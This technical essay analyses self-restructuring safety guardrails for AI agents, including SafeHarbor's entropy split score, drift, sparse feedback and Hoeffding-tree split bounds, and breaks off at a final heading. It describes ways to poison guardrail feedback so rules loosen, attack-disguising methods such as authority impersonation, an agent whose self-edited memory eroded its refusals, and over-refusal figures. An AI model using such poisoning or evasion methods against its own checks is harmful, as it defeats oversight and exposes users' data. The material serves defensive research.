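# Keeping self-restructuring safety rulebases stable under drift and adversarial input

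## What a self-restructuring guardrail is, and what can unsettle it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, send messages and change records on someone's behalf. Many of these actions are irreversible, so developers often place a guardrail between the agent and its tools to check each request or proposed action and allow or refuse it. Some guardrails rely entirely on a second language model to decide. Others consult a rulebase, which is a stored set of rules and the way they are arranged, for example as a flat list, a tree or a memory searched by similarity. A guardrail can err by blocking a legitimate action (a false refusal) or allowing a harmful one (a missed harm).

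A self-restructuring guardrail changes its rules while in use. It adds, retires, divides and combines rules as requests and feedback arrive, whereas most rulebases stay as written. The design in *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that nobody can write down every rule in advance, because whether an action is acceptable often depends on one organisation's own policies and habits. Restructuring means any change to which rules exist or how they are arranged, but not a change to the tallies attached to a rule.

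### One rule becomes two

Suppose a company forbids its agent to send confidential files outside the company. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same rule to illustrate its format. It describes each action by a fixed set of fields (actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context, tool), and a rule pairs a condition on those fields with a verdict. If the company then appoints an audit firm whose staff need the confidential accounts, the rule becomes too broad, and the guardrail has to split it into narrower ones.

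| | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Before | file is confidential, recipient is outside the company | refuse |
| After | file is confidential, recipient is outside the company and is not the audit firm | refuse |
| After | file is confidential, recipient is the audit firm | allow |

The old refusal has to be narrowed at the same time as the permission for the auditors is added. Otherwise, both rules would match the same email and give opposite verdicts, which Nguyen and colleagues define as a conflict.

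When a rule splits, the design must also decide what happens to its evidence. Say the old rule had 400 labelled cases that agreed with its verdict (its support count) and two that disagreed (its contradiction count). If none of the 400 involved the audit firm, they still support the narrower refusal but not the new permission. A design that starts both new rules from zero discards 400 good cases. In a tree the loss can be larger, since replacing a node near the top may discard every branch below it. A sudden loss of accuracy caused this way is called catastrophic restructuring.

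Nguyen and colleagues use "merge" to mean combining two redundant rules that share a verdict, whereas *SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean folding a new case into an existing rule in its rule tree.

### AGrail's editable checklist

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is an early guardrail of this sort. It keeps a memory of safety checks, filed by type of action. When the agent proposes an action, a small model rewrites it in general terms, so that emailing a particular spreadsheet to a particular person becomes something like "send a document to a contact". The guardrail uses this description to look up stored checks. One copy of a language model, the Analyzer, then adds checks for risks the list does not cover and merges or revises repetitive ones. A second copy, the Executor, deletes checks it judges redundant, wrong or obstructive. It carries out the rest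 by reasoning or by calling a tool, such as one that looks up a user's permissions. A single failed check blocks the action. The guardrail saves the edited list to memory, overwriting the old entry if the similarity between the two action descriptions is above 0.8.

The published algorithm takes no user's verdict as input, so only the two models assess whether an edit was an improvement. When Luo and colleagues filled the memory with irrelevant and redundant checks and ran the same action through it repeatedly, the contents moved towards the correct checks and settled after the fourth pass. But the order in which cases arrived affected accuracy. Over three shuffled orders, accuracy was 99.1% ± 1.2 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the editing and 72.8% ± 8.3 points with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Both models are long superseded, but the hazard is general. Kim and colleagues warn that a memory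 that only appends new rules accumulates overlapping ones and comes to depend on the order of arrival.

Self-editing can also erode safety with no attacker present. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent distil lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks into its own memory. Its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The experiment involved only the agent's memory, not a guardrail.

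### Drift

The audit firm's appointment is an example of drift, a change over time in what the guardrail faces. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a change in the joint distribution p(x, y) between two points in a stream, and separates changes in p(x) from changes in p(y|x). For a guardrail, x is a request and y is the right verdict on it.

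A change in p(x), called virtual drift, means that different requests arrive. If the company opens a sales office, its agent may start sending hundreds of price lists to customers. Price lists were always fine to send, but now that there are more of them, a flaw in a rarely used rule about attachments starts to matter. A change in p(y|x), called real drift, means that the right verdict on a given request has changed. For example, emailing the accounts to the audit firm was a leak on Monday and is routine on Tuesday.

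A drift detector is a statistical test that signals when the distribution of a stream has changed. It can find virtual drift from the requests alone, but finding real drift typically requires labels. Monday's email and Tuesday's are identical, and neither shows that a contract was signed in between. In practice the two kinds of drift often occur together. The contract will also bring more mail addressed to auditors, and a detector may catch that increase without showing which verdict is now right.

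Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. It is sudden if the permission takes effect for everyone on the day of signing. In gradual drift, the old and new states coexist for a while as the new one becomes more common. That would happen if the staff who review refusals adopted the policy one by one, and their reports on the same kind of email contradicted each other for some weeks. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) defines recurring drift as the return of an earlier state after an interval. The auditors' access might lapse in June and resume the following spring, and a guardrail that deleted the permission in June would have to relearn it from scratch. Cerqueira and colleagues also list incremental drift, in which a single state keeps shifting with no clear before and after.

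*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes one-off outliers and noise from its definition of drift. This definition is hard to apply because noise and drift both first appear as behaviour that is new to the system, as Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022) observe in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*. For example, one complaint that a guardrail refused an email to the auditors is not enough evidence to distinguish noise from drift.

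### The feedback these systems learn from

More complaints would settle the matter, but they are scarce. Kim and colleagues build their experiments around complaints that arrive irregularly and only for cases the guardrail got wrong. These complaints are also noisy, because users disagree with one another, blame the wrong component, or present a preference as a safety concern.

Feedback is late as well. Stream-learning researchers call the wait between a case and its label verification latency. In *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021) treat a label that never comes as having infinite latency. They found that most work on partly labelled streams assumed that the available labels arrive immediately. The combination of late and missing labels, which a guardrail usually faces, had received much less study. *Yesterday's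 Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the security company Sangfor Technologies. The company learned of new categories of harmful content mainly through customer complaints, such as one from a bank that saw gambling requests get past the guardrail. Handling each new threat manually then took from a few days to a couple of weeks.

Learning only from reported mistakes also distorts the tallies. A rule that is right in 997 cases out of 1,000 has 997 in support and 3 against if every case is labelled, but none in support and 3 against if only mistakes are reported, so it looks as if it has never been right. False refusals are also probably reported more often than missed harms, because an employee whose email bounces notices at once, while a leaked file may go unnoticed for months.

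### Poisoning

Anyone who can file reports can submit false ones. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes poisoning, in which an adversary inserts or modifies training data at the training stage, from evasion, in which the adversary alters an input to the model at the deployment stage. These stages overlap in a guardrail that keeps learning while deployed, because its new rules are based on incoming reports, but the two attacks still differ in purpose.

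An employee who marks a confidential file as public to get it past the guardrail is attempting evasion. If it works, one file leaves and the rulebase stays as it was. If the same employee instead files a dozen reports complaining that the guardrail wrongly refused mail to a certain consultancy, and the guardrail responds by splitting its rule, every later confidential file addressed to that consultancy will pass, whoever sends it. This is poisoning, and it does not require lies: NIST includes clean-label attacks, in which the adversary does not control the labels and relies on the choice of examples. Against a guardrail, that could mean submitting genuine, correctly judged requests, chosen so that the rulebase draws a boundary where the attacker wants it.

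Poisoning differs from noise because an attacker concentrates reports on one rule, whereas honest errors scatter across many. A guardrail that handles randomly flipped labels well may therefore still fail under a much smaller number of coordinated ones.

Telling poisoning from real drift is harder. A dozen honest reports about the audit firm and a dozen false ones about the consultancy have the same form. If three reports are enough to change a rule, the guardrail may learn the auditors' exception within a day, but three false reports are also enough to cause a wrong change. If it takes fifty, the attacker has much more work, but the auditors may wait weeks for their files. Better statistics can improve this tradeoff, but I see no way for them to eliminate it as long as the reports are the only evidence.

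### Measuring stability

The stability of this kind of guardrail depends on its error on new cases, its regressions on old ones, and how much each update restructures its rules.

Error on new cases consists of false refusals and missed harms. Nguyen and colleagues measure both with a macro-averaged F1 score. For each verdict, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of requests given that verdict that deserved it) and recall (the share of requests deserving that verdict that received it). The macro average gives the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse" equal weight, even when harmful requests are rare.

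A regression is a case the guardrail decided correctly before an update and wrongly after it. Formally, let C be a set of labelled cases (e, y) that the old policy decides correctly, and let G_new(e) be the new policy's decision on case e. The regressions are then

Reg = {(e, y) in C : G_new(e) ≠ y}.

Under this definition, a policy also regresses if it stops giving a verdict on a case it used to get right. The formula assumes that the stored labels are still correct, but real drift makes some of them wrong. Last year's correct refusals to email the audit firm are labelled "refuse" in C, so the split in the example above counts as a regression on each one until somebody relabels or removes it. A guardrail that is too strict about preventing regressions will therefore block changes it should make.

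The simplest measure of restructuring is a count of edits. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, offer a finer measure for decision trees, which sort cases through a sequence of tests. They treat a tree as a collection of paths from root to leaf, each of which works like a rule. The distance between two paths adds up how far their conditions differ on each feature, plus a penalty λ if their verdicts differ. The distance between two trees comes from the best matching between their paths. In the example, suppose the recipient field lists twenty outside organisations. Dropping the audit firm from the refusal changes one entry in twenty, a distance of 0.05. The new permission has no match in the old rulebase, so it counts according to how much of the feature ranges it covers, which makes the split a small change. In six medical case studies, Bertsimas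 and Digalakis found that choosing more stable trees improved stability by 38% on average and reduced predictive power by 4.6%.

None of the three quantities can substitute for the others. A guardrail could rebuild its whole rulebase without changing any verdicts, so it would have no regressions, but people who had reviewed the old rules would have to start over. Reversing the verdict of one broad rule is a single edit that might cause hundreds of regressions. A frozen rulebase has no restructuring and no regressions, but its error on new cases rises with every drift.

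The standard way to measure error on new cases when a system never stops learning is prequential evaluation, also called test-then-train, which scores the system on each new batch before it learns from that batch. In each round of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the guardrail decides a batch of cases it has not seen, the experimenters reveal labels for some of them, and the guardrail updates before the next batch arrives.

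Haug and colleagues note that a running average over all batches is pessimistic because it includes the poor results of the first rounds. They describe two remedies, a sliding window that drops old results and a fading factor that reduces their weight. A running average can also overstate the current accuracy of a guardrail that breaks late. If accuracy is 90% for nine equal batches and falls to 50% in the tenth after a bad split, the running average is still 86%, while a window over the last two batches gives 70%. The order of the stream also matters, because shuffling a dataset removes any drift it contained. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle on purpose before injecting a change at a known point, so they can measure how long a detector takes to respond.

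## SafeHarbor: a rule tree that grows by an entropy score

SafeHarbor, which Liu and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, learns its rules from labelled examples instead of complaints. Each example is a trajectory, a record of an agent's run that consists of the request, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Liu and colleagues filled the rulebase from AgentAlign, a synthetic dataset with 4,956 harmful and 13,793 benign instances, and tested it on other benchmarks. A formula determines when the tree grows, and a single trajectory can change the tree.

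### The tree and its paired rules

An encoder turns each request into an embedding, a vector of length 1 whose direction reflects the meaning of the text. The similarity of two requests is the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. SafeHarbor groups harmful trajectories with similar embeddings into clusters, which correspond to broad risks such as privacy invasion. Each cluster has a centroid, the mean of its members' vectors, which is used only to route a search to the right part of the tree, where the leaves contain the rules.

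Each leaf pairs a prohibition with an exemption. In one of the paper's case studies, an administrator asks the agent to find an SSH configuration file and run a backup script. The retrieved leaf prohibits unauthorised copying or reading of private files, but its exemption covers backing up a work document, and the guardrail allows the request. In the company example, one leaf could hold both the ban on sending confidential files outside and the exception for the audit firm. This avoids having two rules with opposite verdicts, but both clauses are free text, so a language model has to decide which applies to a given email.

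SafeHarbor first uses a small neural network, the safety projector, to give each request a harm score based on how close it is to a learned "harmful" centre compared with a "benign" one. A second score measures the request's similarity to the nearest example in the benign dataset. If the harm score is below 0.2 and the benign similarity is above 0.65, the request passes without further checks. Otherwise, SafeHarbor picks the clusters whose centroids are most similar to the request, takes the best-matching leaf from each, and gives those rules to a language model acting as judge, normally the same model that runs the agent.

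In Liu and colleagues' threshold analysis, the cautious settings they recommend sent only 23% to 25% of benign requests down the fast path, although they expect it to handle most traffic. The same settings let under 0.5% of harmful requests through. A harmful request that takes this path is not checked against any rule, so editing the tree cannot stop it. The published update procedure also leaves the projector unchanged after training, so this part of the guardrail does not adapt if drift brings in requests unlike the training data.

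### Three ways to store an attack

Before storing an attack, SafeHarbor uses a language model to disguise it by breaking the harmful request into innocent-looking steps, presenting it as an order from someone in authority, or giving it a fictional or educational setting. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, detected 90.4% of the original attacks but only 29.8% of the disguised ones.

The paper's Algorithm 1 then processes the harmful trajectories one at a time. For each one, it finds the cluster with the nearest centroid and the three nearest benign examples. A language model contrasts the harmful trajectory with those examples and writes a new prohibition and exemption. Two thresholds determine where the new pair goes.

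| Test | Change to the tree |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the nearest centroid is below 0.5 | Create a new cluster with one leaf |
| Similarity is at least 0.5 and the entropy gain is above 0.7 | Add a new leaf to that cluster |
| Similarity is at least 0.5 and the entropy gain is 0.7 or less | Rewrite the rules in the most similar existing leaf |

Liu and colleagues describe this as "dynamic node splitting and merging", but they use both words unusually. Splitting adds a new leaf without dividing an old one. For example, a leaf that bans all confidential mail to outsiders still does so after a narrower leaf is added beside it, and the narrower rule helps only when the search retrieves it. Merging rewrites an existing leaf. The printed algorithm never joins two existing leaves, deletes one or undoes a change. The paper's appendix calls the 0.5 threshold a setting for "redundancy pruning", but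 no step in the algorithm prunes anything.

All three branches write to the tree, so every harmful trajectory causes an edit. The tree keeps no support or contradiction counts, and no second example has to confirm the first. A benign example never starts an edit. If the guardrail refuses mail to the newly appointed auditors, the refusal changes nothing until somebody adds such emails to the benign dataset. This immediately raises the benign similarity of later ones and may get a few onto the fast path. The exemption in the leaf changes only when a new attack lands nearby and the auditors' emails are among its three nearest benign neighbours.

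Repeatedly rewriting a leaf also tends to broaden its prohibition and lengthen its list of exemptions. Each time, the language model receives the old and new pairs of clauses, with instructions to keep the more general prohibition and combine the exemptions so that they cover the valid benign cases from both. The instructions don't include narrowing a prohibition or removing an expired exemption, so the auditors' exemption could easily outlast their contract.

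The algorithm replaces the old wording without first testing the new wording on past cases. SafeHarbor is less at risk than a decision tree of losing a whole branch at once, because no step replaces a node that has other nodes beneath it. The comparable danger is a bad rewrite of a leaf that has absorbed many earlier attacks. How often that can happen depends on how often the entropy test sends a new entry to the third branch.

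### What the entropy score measures

The test compares a cluster's entropy before and after the newcomer joins. Each member i, with embedding z_i, gets a weight that grows with its similarity to the centroid c:

p_i = exp(Sim(z_i, c)/γ) / Σ_j exp(Sim(z_j, c)/γ)

A smaller temperature γ concentrates more of the weight on the members nearest the centroid. The cluster's entropy, in bits, is H = −Σ p_i log2 p_i, and the gain is the entropy with the new member minus the entropy without it.

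Liu and colleagues interpret a high gain as a sign that the new item is far from the centroid and that the current rule does not cover it. They took the idea from online decision trees, including the Hoeffding tree, which splits only after collecting enough examples. In a decision tree, however, information gain measures how well a split separates the labels, and SafeHarbor's formula contains no labels.

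The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's formulas. Assume first that the centroid stays fixed while the newcomer is tried out. If the newcomer's weight is q, every old weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − q. The new entropy is then h(q) + (1 − q)H, where h(q) = −q log2 q − (1 − q) log2(1 − q) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities q and 1 − q. Subtracting the old entropy gives

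gain = h(q) − qH.

A newcomer's score is largest at q = 1/(1 + 2^H), where it equals log2(1 + 2^−H). If a cluster has n members that are all equally similar to the centroid, H is log2 n and the maximum score is log2(1 + 1/n). This is 1 bit for a cluster with one member, 0.585 for two, 0.415 for three and 0.138 for ten. Once such a cluster has two or more members, no newcomer can reach the threshold of 0.7, however unusual it is.

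A cluster of exactly two members always has an entropy of 1 bit, because two vectors of equal length are equally similar to their mean. Three members can have at most log2 3 = 1.585 bits, so adding a third gains at most 0.585 bits, regardless of the temperature γ or whether the centroid moves. For larger clusters, the gain depends on γ, which the paper does not state. With γ = 1 and similarities between 0 and 1, the gain stays below 0.6 bits for every cluster of two or more, even if the centroid moves.

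The score also responds to novelty in the wrong direction. With a fixed centroid, the gain peaks at any temperature when the newcomer's similarity to the centroid equals the existing members' average, weighted by p_i. Below that average, the less similar the newcomer is, the lower it scores. If ten members each have a similarity of 0.8 and γ = 1, a typical newcomer at 0.8 gets a gain of 0.138 bits and an outlier at 0.5 gets 0.133. This difference is tiny compared with the effect of cluster size, which lowers the maximum gain from 1 bit with one existing member to 0.138 bits with ten.

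A low temperature can put the threshold back within reach, but it wrongly favours newcomers that closely resemble existing members. Consider three members with similarities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.70, and a temperature of γ = 0.05. Nearly all the weight is on the closest member, so the entropy is only 0.12 bits. A newcomer at about 0.95 adds 0.94 bits and receives its own leaf, while one at 0.5 adds about 0.002 bits and is absorbed into an existing leaf. If SafeHarbor recomputes the centroid at such low temperatures, clusters of three or more could behave differently, so this part of the result is not general.

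Under the printed formulas, the score mostly measures how many members a cluster has. The earlier 0.5 similarity test detects novelty and sends distant attacks to new clusters. At γ = 1, the first attack in a region starts a cluster, the second gets its own leaf and every later one triggers a rewrite, so no cluster has more than two leaves. The second attack gets a separate rule even if the third is more distinctive, so the shape of the tree depends on the order in which attacks arrive.

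Two remarks in the paper bear on whether the real system behaves this way. Liu and colleagues found an average gain of around 0.6 for their generated attacks and set the threshold slightly above it. The formulas would produce an average near 0.6 if most comparisons involved clusters of two. That could happen if a rewrite changes a leaf's text without adding the new embedding to the cluster, and the printed algorithm shows only the change of text. But they also describe a threshold of 0.9 as too strict compared with 0.7. At γ = 1, both thresholds would produce identical trees, because adding a second member to a cluster always gives a gain above 0.95. Either the temperature was lower or the released code calculates the score differently.

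### Results on AgentHarm

The main test used *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024), a benchmark of 110 harmful tasks for agents with simulated tools, each written in four wordings. Each harmful task has a benign counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful task is to order a forged passport by email, and its counterpart is to report a lost passport to a consulate. The refusal rate is the share of tasks the agent declines. A separate score measures how much of each task it completes, mostly through hand-written checks such as whether it emailed the right address. The score should be low on harmful tasks and high on benign ones, although an agent can lose points on benign tasks through lack of skill as well as by refusing.

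Liu and colleagues compared SafeHarbor on GPT-4o with several defences, including Llama Guard 3 and A-Mem, a general-purpose memory for agents that reorganises itself.

| Defence on GPT-4o | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Benign score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 50.0% | 44.2% |
| A-Mem | 86.9% | 9.1% | 61.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 95.5% | 29.0% | 52.4% |
| SafeHarbor | 93.2% | 25.0% | 63.6% |

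With GPT-4o, SafeHarbor had the highest benign score and came close to Llama Guard on harmful tasks, but it still refused a quarter of the benign ones. GPT-4o is an old model that refused half of the benign tasks with no guardrail, so much of the improvement came from making an over-cautious model more willing. Models that started out less cautious refused more benign tasks with SafeHarbor. GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 2.8% to 5.6% on benign tasks and from 69.3% to 84.9% on harmful ones. Qwen3-32B's rose from 1.1% to 17.6% on benign tasks and from 40.8% to 94.3% on harmful ones.

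SafeHarbor gave weaker protection on Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 cases and covers more kinds of risk. GPT-4o with SafeHarbor defended successfully in 62.1% of the cases that involved acting in an environment, up from 42.6% without it.

A separate experiment tested five models as judges, with and without the retrieved rules. For all five, the rules reduced false refusals but increased missed harms. With GPT-4o as judge, false refusals fell from 42.3% to 12.0%, while missed harms rose from 1.4% to 9.1%. Overall accuracy improved from 78.1% to 88.4%, so the trade-off may well be worthwhile. But these results mean the rules act largely as permissions, and a wrong exemption could be more dangerous than a wrong prohibition.

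The judge's prompt probably contributes to this leniency. It describes the user as an authorised administrator and instructs the judge to be helpful in all ambiguous cases. Assuming the user is authorised is strange for a guardrail whose training attacks include impersonating someone in authority.

The strongest evidence for the tree is a test in which Liu and colleagues flattened the rules into a list. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, refusals of harmful requests fell from 89.2% to 48.9%, and refusals of benign ones rose from 9.1% to 37.3%. A change in strictness alone would not make both errors much worse. They attribute the decline to noisy retrieval, which is supported by a related measurement in which an LLM judged 25.8% of what SafeHarbor retrieved to be irrelevant, against 78.1% for a standard flat search. The size of the decline is still surprising, because a flat search over the same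 leaves, with the same similarity measure, would find the single closest leaf at least as reliably as the tree does. The benefit may come from taking one leaf from each of several clusters, which gives the judge more varied rules.

Removing the exemptions had a smaller effect. Harmful refusals rose by 5.1 points to 94.3%, but benign refusals rose to 25.0%.

Neither of these experiments tests the entropy score, since clusters could improve retrieval regardless of how the leaves got there. The comparison of gain thresholds comes closest, and a threshold of 0.7 retrieved the most relevant rules. But that comparison did not measure refusals or compare the score with a simpler criterion, such as giving each cluster two leaves.

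### What happened as the memory grew

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added attacks from AgentAlign in stages and tested the guardrail on AgentHarm after each stage, again with Qwen2.5-7B. They switched off the projector and the disguising of attacks to isolate the effect of memory growth.

| Attacks added | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Benign score |
|---|---|---|---|
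| 250 | 87.5% | 19.3% | 42.9% |
| 500 | 86.4% | 15.9% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 | 88.6% | 8.0% | 48.5% |
| 1,500 | 89.2% | 14.2% | 44.2% |
| 2,000 | 89.2% | 14.2% | 42.7% |

Up to 1,000 attacks, the extra rules more than halved false refusals. By 1,500, false refusals had risen again, and refusals of harmful requests had barely improved. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an excess of raw attacks, which made the guardrail too conservative. The rewriting instructions are a plausible cause, because each merge keeps the more general ban. If so, the design can't fix the problem, because it can neither narrow nor remove a rule.

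The evidence for this reversal is weak. *AgentHarm*'s test set has 176 prompts, but *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) explains that these are 44 scenarios in four wordings each. A rise from 8.0% to 14.2% means 25 refusals instead of 14, and as few as three scenarios could account for the 11 extra ones. A standard test that treats the prompts as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06, and the real uncertainty is larger because wordings of the same scenario are not independent.

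In the ablation study, SafeHarbor without disguised attacks refused 25.0% of benign tasks. This result also fits the upward trend if that version used all 4,956 harmful trajectories in their raw form. The full system, which disguises them, refused only 9.1%, so a large memory is not harmful in itself, and the variety of what goes into it seems to matter more.

### Drift and poisoning

The paper calls the staged experiment an analysis of online adaptation, but it did not test drift. The attacks all came from one dataset, the benchmark stayed the same, and no verdict changed from right to wrong during the experiment. It also was not a prequential evaluation. Liu and colleagues did not try an ordered stream in which the mix of requests shifts, and they did not feed the memory false examples.

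False examples could do damage at several points in the algorithm. One legitimate action labelled as an attack is enough to produce a ban. An attacker who could add to the benign dataset might place three examples close to a planned attack, so that the model uses them as the contrast when it writes the next exemption nearby. Chosen examples could also shift a cluster's centroid and misdirect the search. How easy this would be depends on who supplies the labels after deployment, which the design doesn't specify.

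Membrane, a similar guardrail, has undergone both kinds of test (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *MEMBRANE*). It also pairs each ban with an exemption, but it learns from the attacks it encounters in use, whereas Choi, Yang and colleagues describe SafeHarbor as building its rules offline. A language model can create, update or delete Membrane's entries, and ordinary code rejects any write that duplicates an existing entry or breaks the required format.

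To simulate a new threat, Choi and colleagues built the memory from five jailbreak methods and then sent it a stream of attacks using a sixth. They evaluated it prequentially and repeated the streams in several random orders. They held out each of the six methods in turn on two benchmarks, for 12 tests in all, and compared the results with those of the same memory with learning switched off. Learning improved the balance between missed harms and false refusals in 11 of the 12 tests, but false refusals also rose in 11. The biggest gain was against a persuasion attack on AgentHarm, where missed harms fell from 73.9% to 34.5% while false refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. The streams contained only virtual drift, so the results don't show how a paired memory would cope with a rule that has become wrong, as the ban did when the auditors arrived.

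Choi and colleagues tested poisoning on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests to chatbots. At a poisoning rate of 20%, an attacker who controlled the feedback raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4% when trying to cause refusals. When trying to enable jailbreaks, the attacker raised missed harms only from 2.1% to 2.5%. An attacker who could write directly into the memory raised false refusals to 32.1%, but the rate returned to 10.8% when the search gave unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight.

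SafeHarbor may not resist the feedback attack as well as Membrane did. The attack had little effect on Membrane partly because the search retrieved poisoned entries at most 7.5% of the time, and a filter then removed over a third of those. In SafeHarbor, a false example that resembles earlier attacks is likely to end up in the wording of an existing leaf, which the search retrieves for every similar request. Reducing the weight of unvetted material would also be harder, because a single leaf can mix clauses from trusted and untrusted sources, and the algorithm doesn't record the source of each clause.

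## Hoeffding trees: how much evidence a split needs

SafeHarbor can change its tree after a single attack, whereas the online decision trees that inspired its entropy score split a node only after many labelled examples have reached it. Most of these trees descend from the Hoeffding tree, which Domingos and Hulten introduced in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* in 2000 for data that arrive faster than a computer can store them. One of their tests used a university's web traffic, which peaked at 17,400 requests a minute. The task was to predict whether anyone would visit a given site in the next hour, so the traffic itself supplied the labels an hour later, far sooner than a guardrail gets its labels.

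### The split test

A Hoeffding tree starts as a single leaf and grows by replacing leaves with tests. Each example travels down from the root to a leaf, which adds it to a table of counts and then discards it. The table records how often each value of each field has occurred with each verdict. The leaf predicts the most common verdict among the examples that reached it.

From the counts, the leaf can calculate the information gain of every field X. This is the entropy of the verdicts at the leaf minus the average entropy of the groups that a split on X would create:

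G(X) = H(leaf) − Σ_v (n_v/n) H(leaf_v)

Here n_v is the number of the leaf's n examples with X = v. A leaf with equal numbers of refusals and permissions has an entropy of 1 bit. Splitting it on a field that separates the two perfectly gains 1 bit, and an irrelevant field gains almost nothing.

The field with the highest gain so far may be ahead by luck. Domingos and Hulten therefore take the gap between the best and second-best fields, ΔG, and split only if it exceeds

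ε = sqrt(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R is the range of the measured quantity, which they set to 1 bit for two verdicts, and δ is the accepted probability of error. The formula comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 for averages of independent, bounded observations. Whatever the distribution, the true mean is at most ε below the measured mean with probability at least 1 − δ.

Solving for n gives n = R² ln(1/δ) / (2ΔG²). With R = 1 and Domingos and Hulten's usual setting of δ = 10^-7, a gap of 0.1 needs about 806 examples and a gap of 0.05 needs about 3,220. Halving the gap quadruples the number of examples needed. Greater confidence requires relatively few more, since making δ a thousand times smaller adds only 345 examples at a gap of 0.1.

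Their implementation, VFDT (Very Fast Decision Tree), adds two shortcuts. Recalculating the gains takes time, so a leaf runs the test only once every 200 examples. A steady gap of 0.1 therefore passes at the fifth check, after 1,000 examples. If two fields are almost equally good, the test could delay a split indefinitely, so VFDT also has a tie threshold, τ, normally 0.05. Once ε falls below τ, the leaf splits on the current leader. With R = 1, that happens after about 3,220 examples.

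The tie threshold proved essential. In one experiment, VFDT grew only 65 nodes and reached 72.9% accuracy without it, compared with about 8,000 nodes and 86.9% with it. But the threshold also makes a leaf with mixed verdicts split after a set number of examples, even on very weak evidence. Measured information gain is almost never exactly zero, so some field will nearly always have the highest gain, even if none of them matters.

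A Hoeffding tree never revises a split, so its only protection against a bad one is to wait for enough examples before splitting. Domingos and Hulten compared the whole tree with the one a learner would build from infinitely many examples. They proved that the expected share of examples that take different paths through the two trees is at most δ/p, where p is the probability that an example reaching any given level stops at a leaf there. This holds because each node on a path has at most a δ chance of containing the wrong test, and an average path has 1/p nodes. With p = 1% and δ = 10^-7, the expected share is at most one example in 100,000.

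### What this means for a guardrail

Suppose the company's guardrail receives five labelled cases a day. If every case reached the same leaf, a leaf that needs 806 examples would split after about five months, and one that needs 3,220 would take 21 months. If the cases were spread evenly across ten leaves, the waits would be ten times as long.

The auditors might not have to wait that long, because cases the leaf has already counted also contribute to n. Suppose a leaf holds 400 correct refusals of confidential mail to outsiders, and permissions for mail to the audit firm are added one at a time. After two permissions, splitting on the recipient would separate the verdicts perfectly, but the gain is only 0.045 bits because the leaf was already nearly pure, and ε is 0.14. After nine, the gain reaches 0.153 bits and exceeds ε, provided that the guardrail runs the test after every report and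 no other field has any gain.

The second condition is unlikely to hold, because mail to the auditors probably also differs from other mail in its stated purpose, and perhaps in its sender. If "purpose is audit" separates the cases as well as "recipient is the audit firm", the gap between the two fields is zero and the test never passes. The leaf would then split only at the tie deadline, after about 3,220 cases, even though either field would have been a good choice from the ninth permission onwards.

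### Why the original guarantee fails

The test compares only the two leading fields. Domingos and Hulten assumed that the others were too far behind to matter, but Manapragada, Webb and Salehi (2018), in *Extremely Fast Decision Tree*, note that the risk of overlooking a better field grows with the number of fields. Dividing δ by the number of comparisons with the leader corrects this flaw and requires few extra examples. With eight fields, there are seven comparisons, and the requirement at a gap of 0.1 rises from 806 examples to about 900.

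A larger error concerns the range R. In 2013, Matuszyk, Krempl and Spiliopoulou pointed out in *Correcting the Usage of the Hoeffding Inequality in Stream Mining* that the difference between two gains can be negative. If each gain lies between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1, so its range is 2. Using R = 2 instead of 1 doubles ε and quadruples the number of examples needed for a split, to about 3,220 for a gap of 0.1.

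The deepest problem is that Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages, and information gain is not an average. The inequality requires one number for each example, but a single email has no information gain, because gain is a property of the whole table of counts. Domingos and Hulten stated that their guarantee holds only if the gain at a node can be viewed as an average over its examples, and they believed the usual measures met this condition. In 2013, Rutkowski, Pietruczuk and colleagues showed in *Decision trees for mining data streams based on the McDiarmid's bound* that neither information gain nor the Gini index, another common measure of how mixed a leaf is, meets it.

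A leaf with few examples can split on a coincidence. Suppose it has seen one permitted email and one refused email. Any field on which they differ scores the maximum gain of 1 bit, even if it has nothing to do with the verdict. At δ = 0.05, ε after two examples is 0.87, so the test would accept such a field if no other field scored close to it. At δ = 10^-7, nine examples could be enough for the same mistake. VFDT is protected from these coincidences because it checks only every 200 examples, but a guardrail that tested after each report would lose that protection.

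Matuszyk and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a single node with two fields and a known correct choice. At δ = 0.05, a valid test should choose the wrong field in at most 5,000 of 100,000 runs. The original test chose wrong in 25,738. Doubling ε reduced the errors to 1,931 but raised the average wait from 117 examples to 1,672. For a fixed gap, doubling ε should only quadruple the wait. It grew fourteenfold, probably because the original test often stopped early when chance produced a large enough gap.

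### The repairs and what they cost

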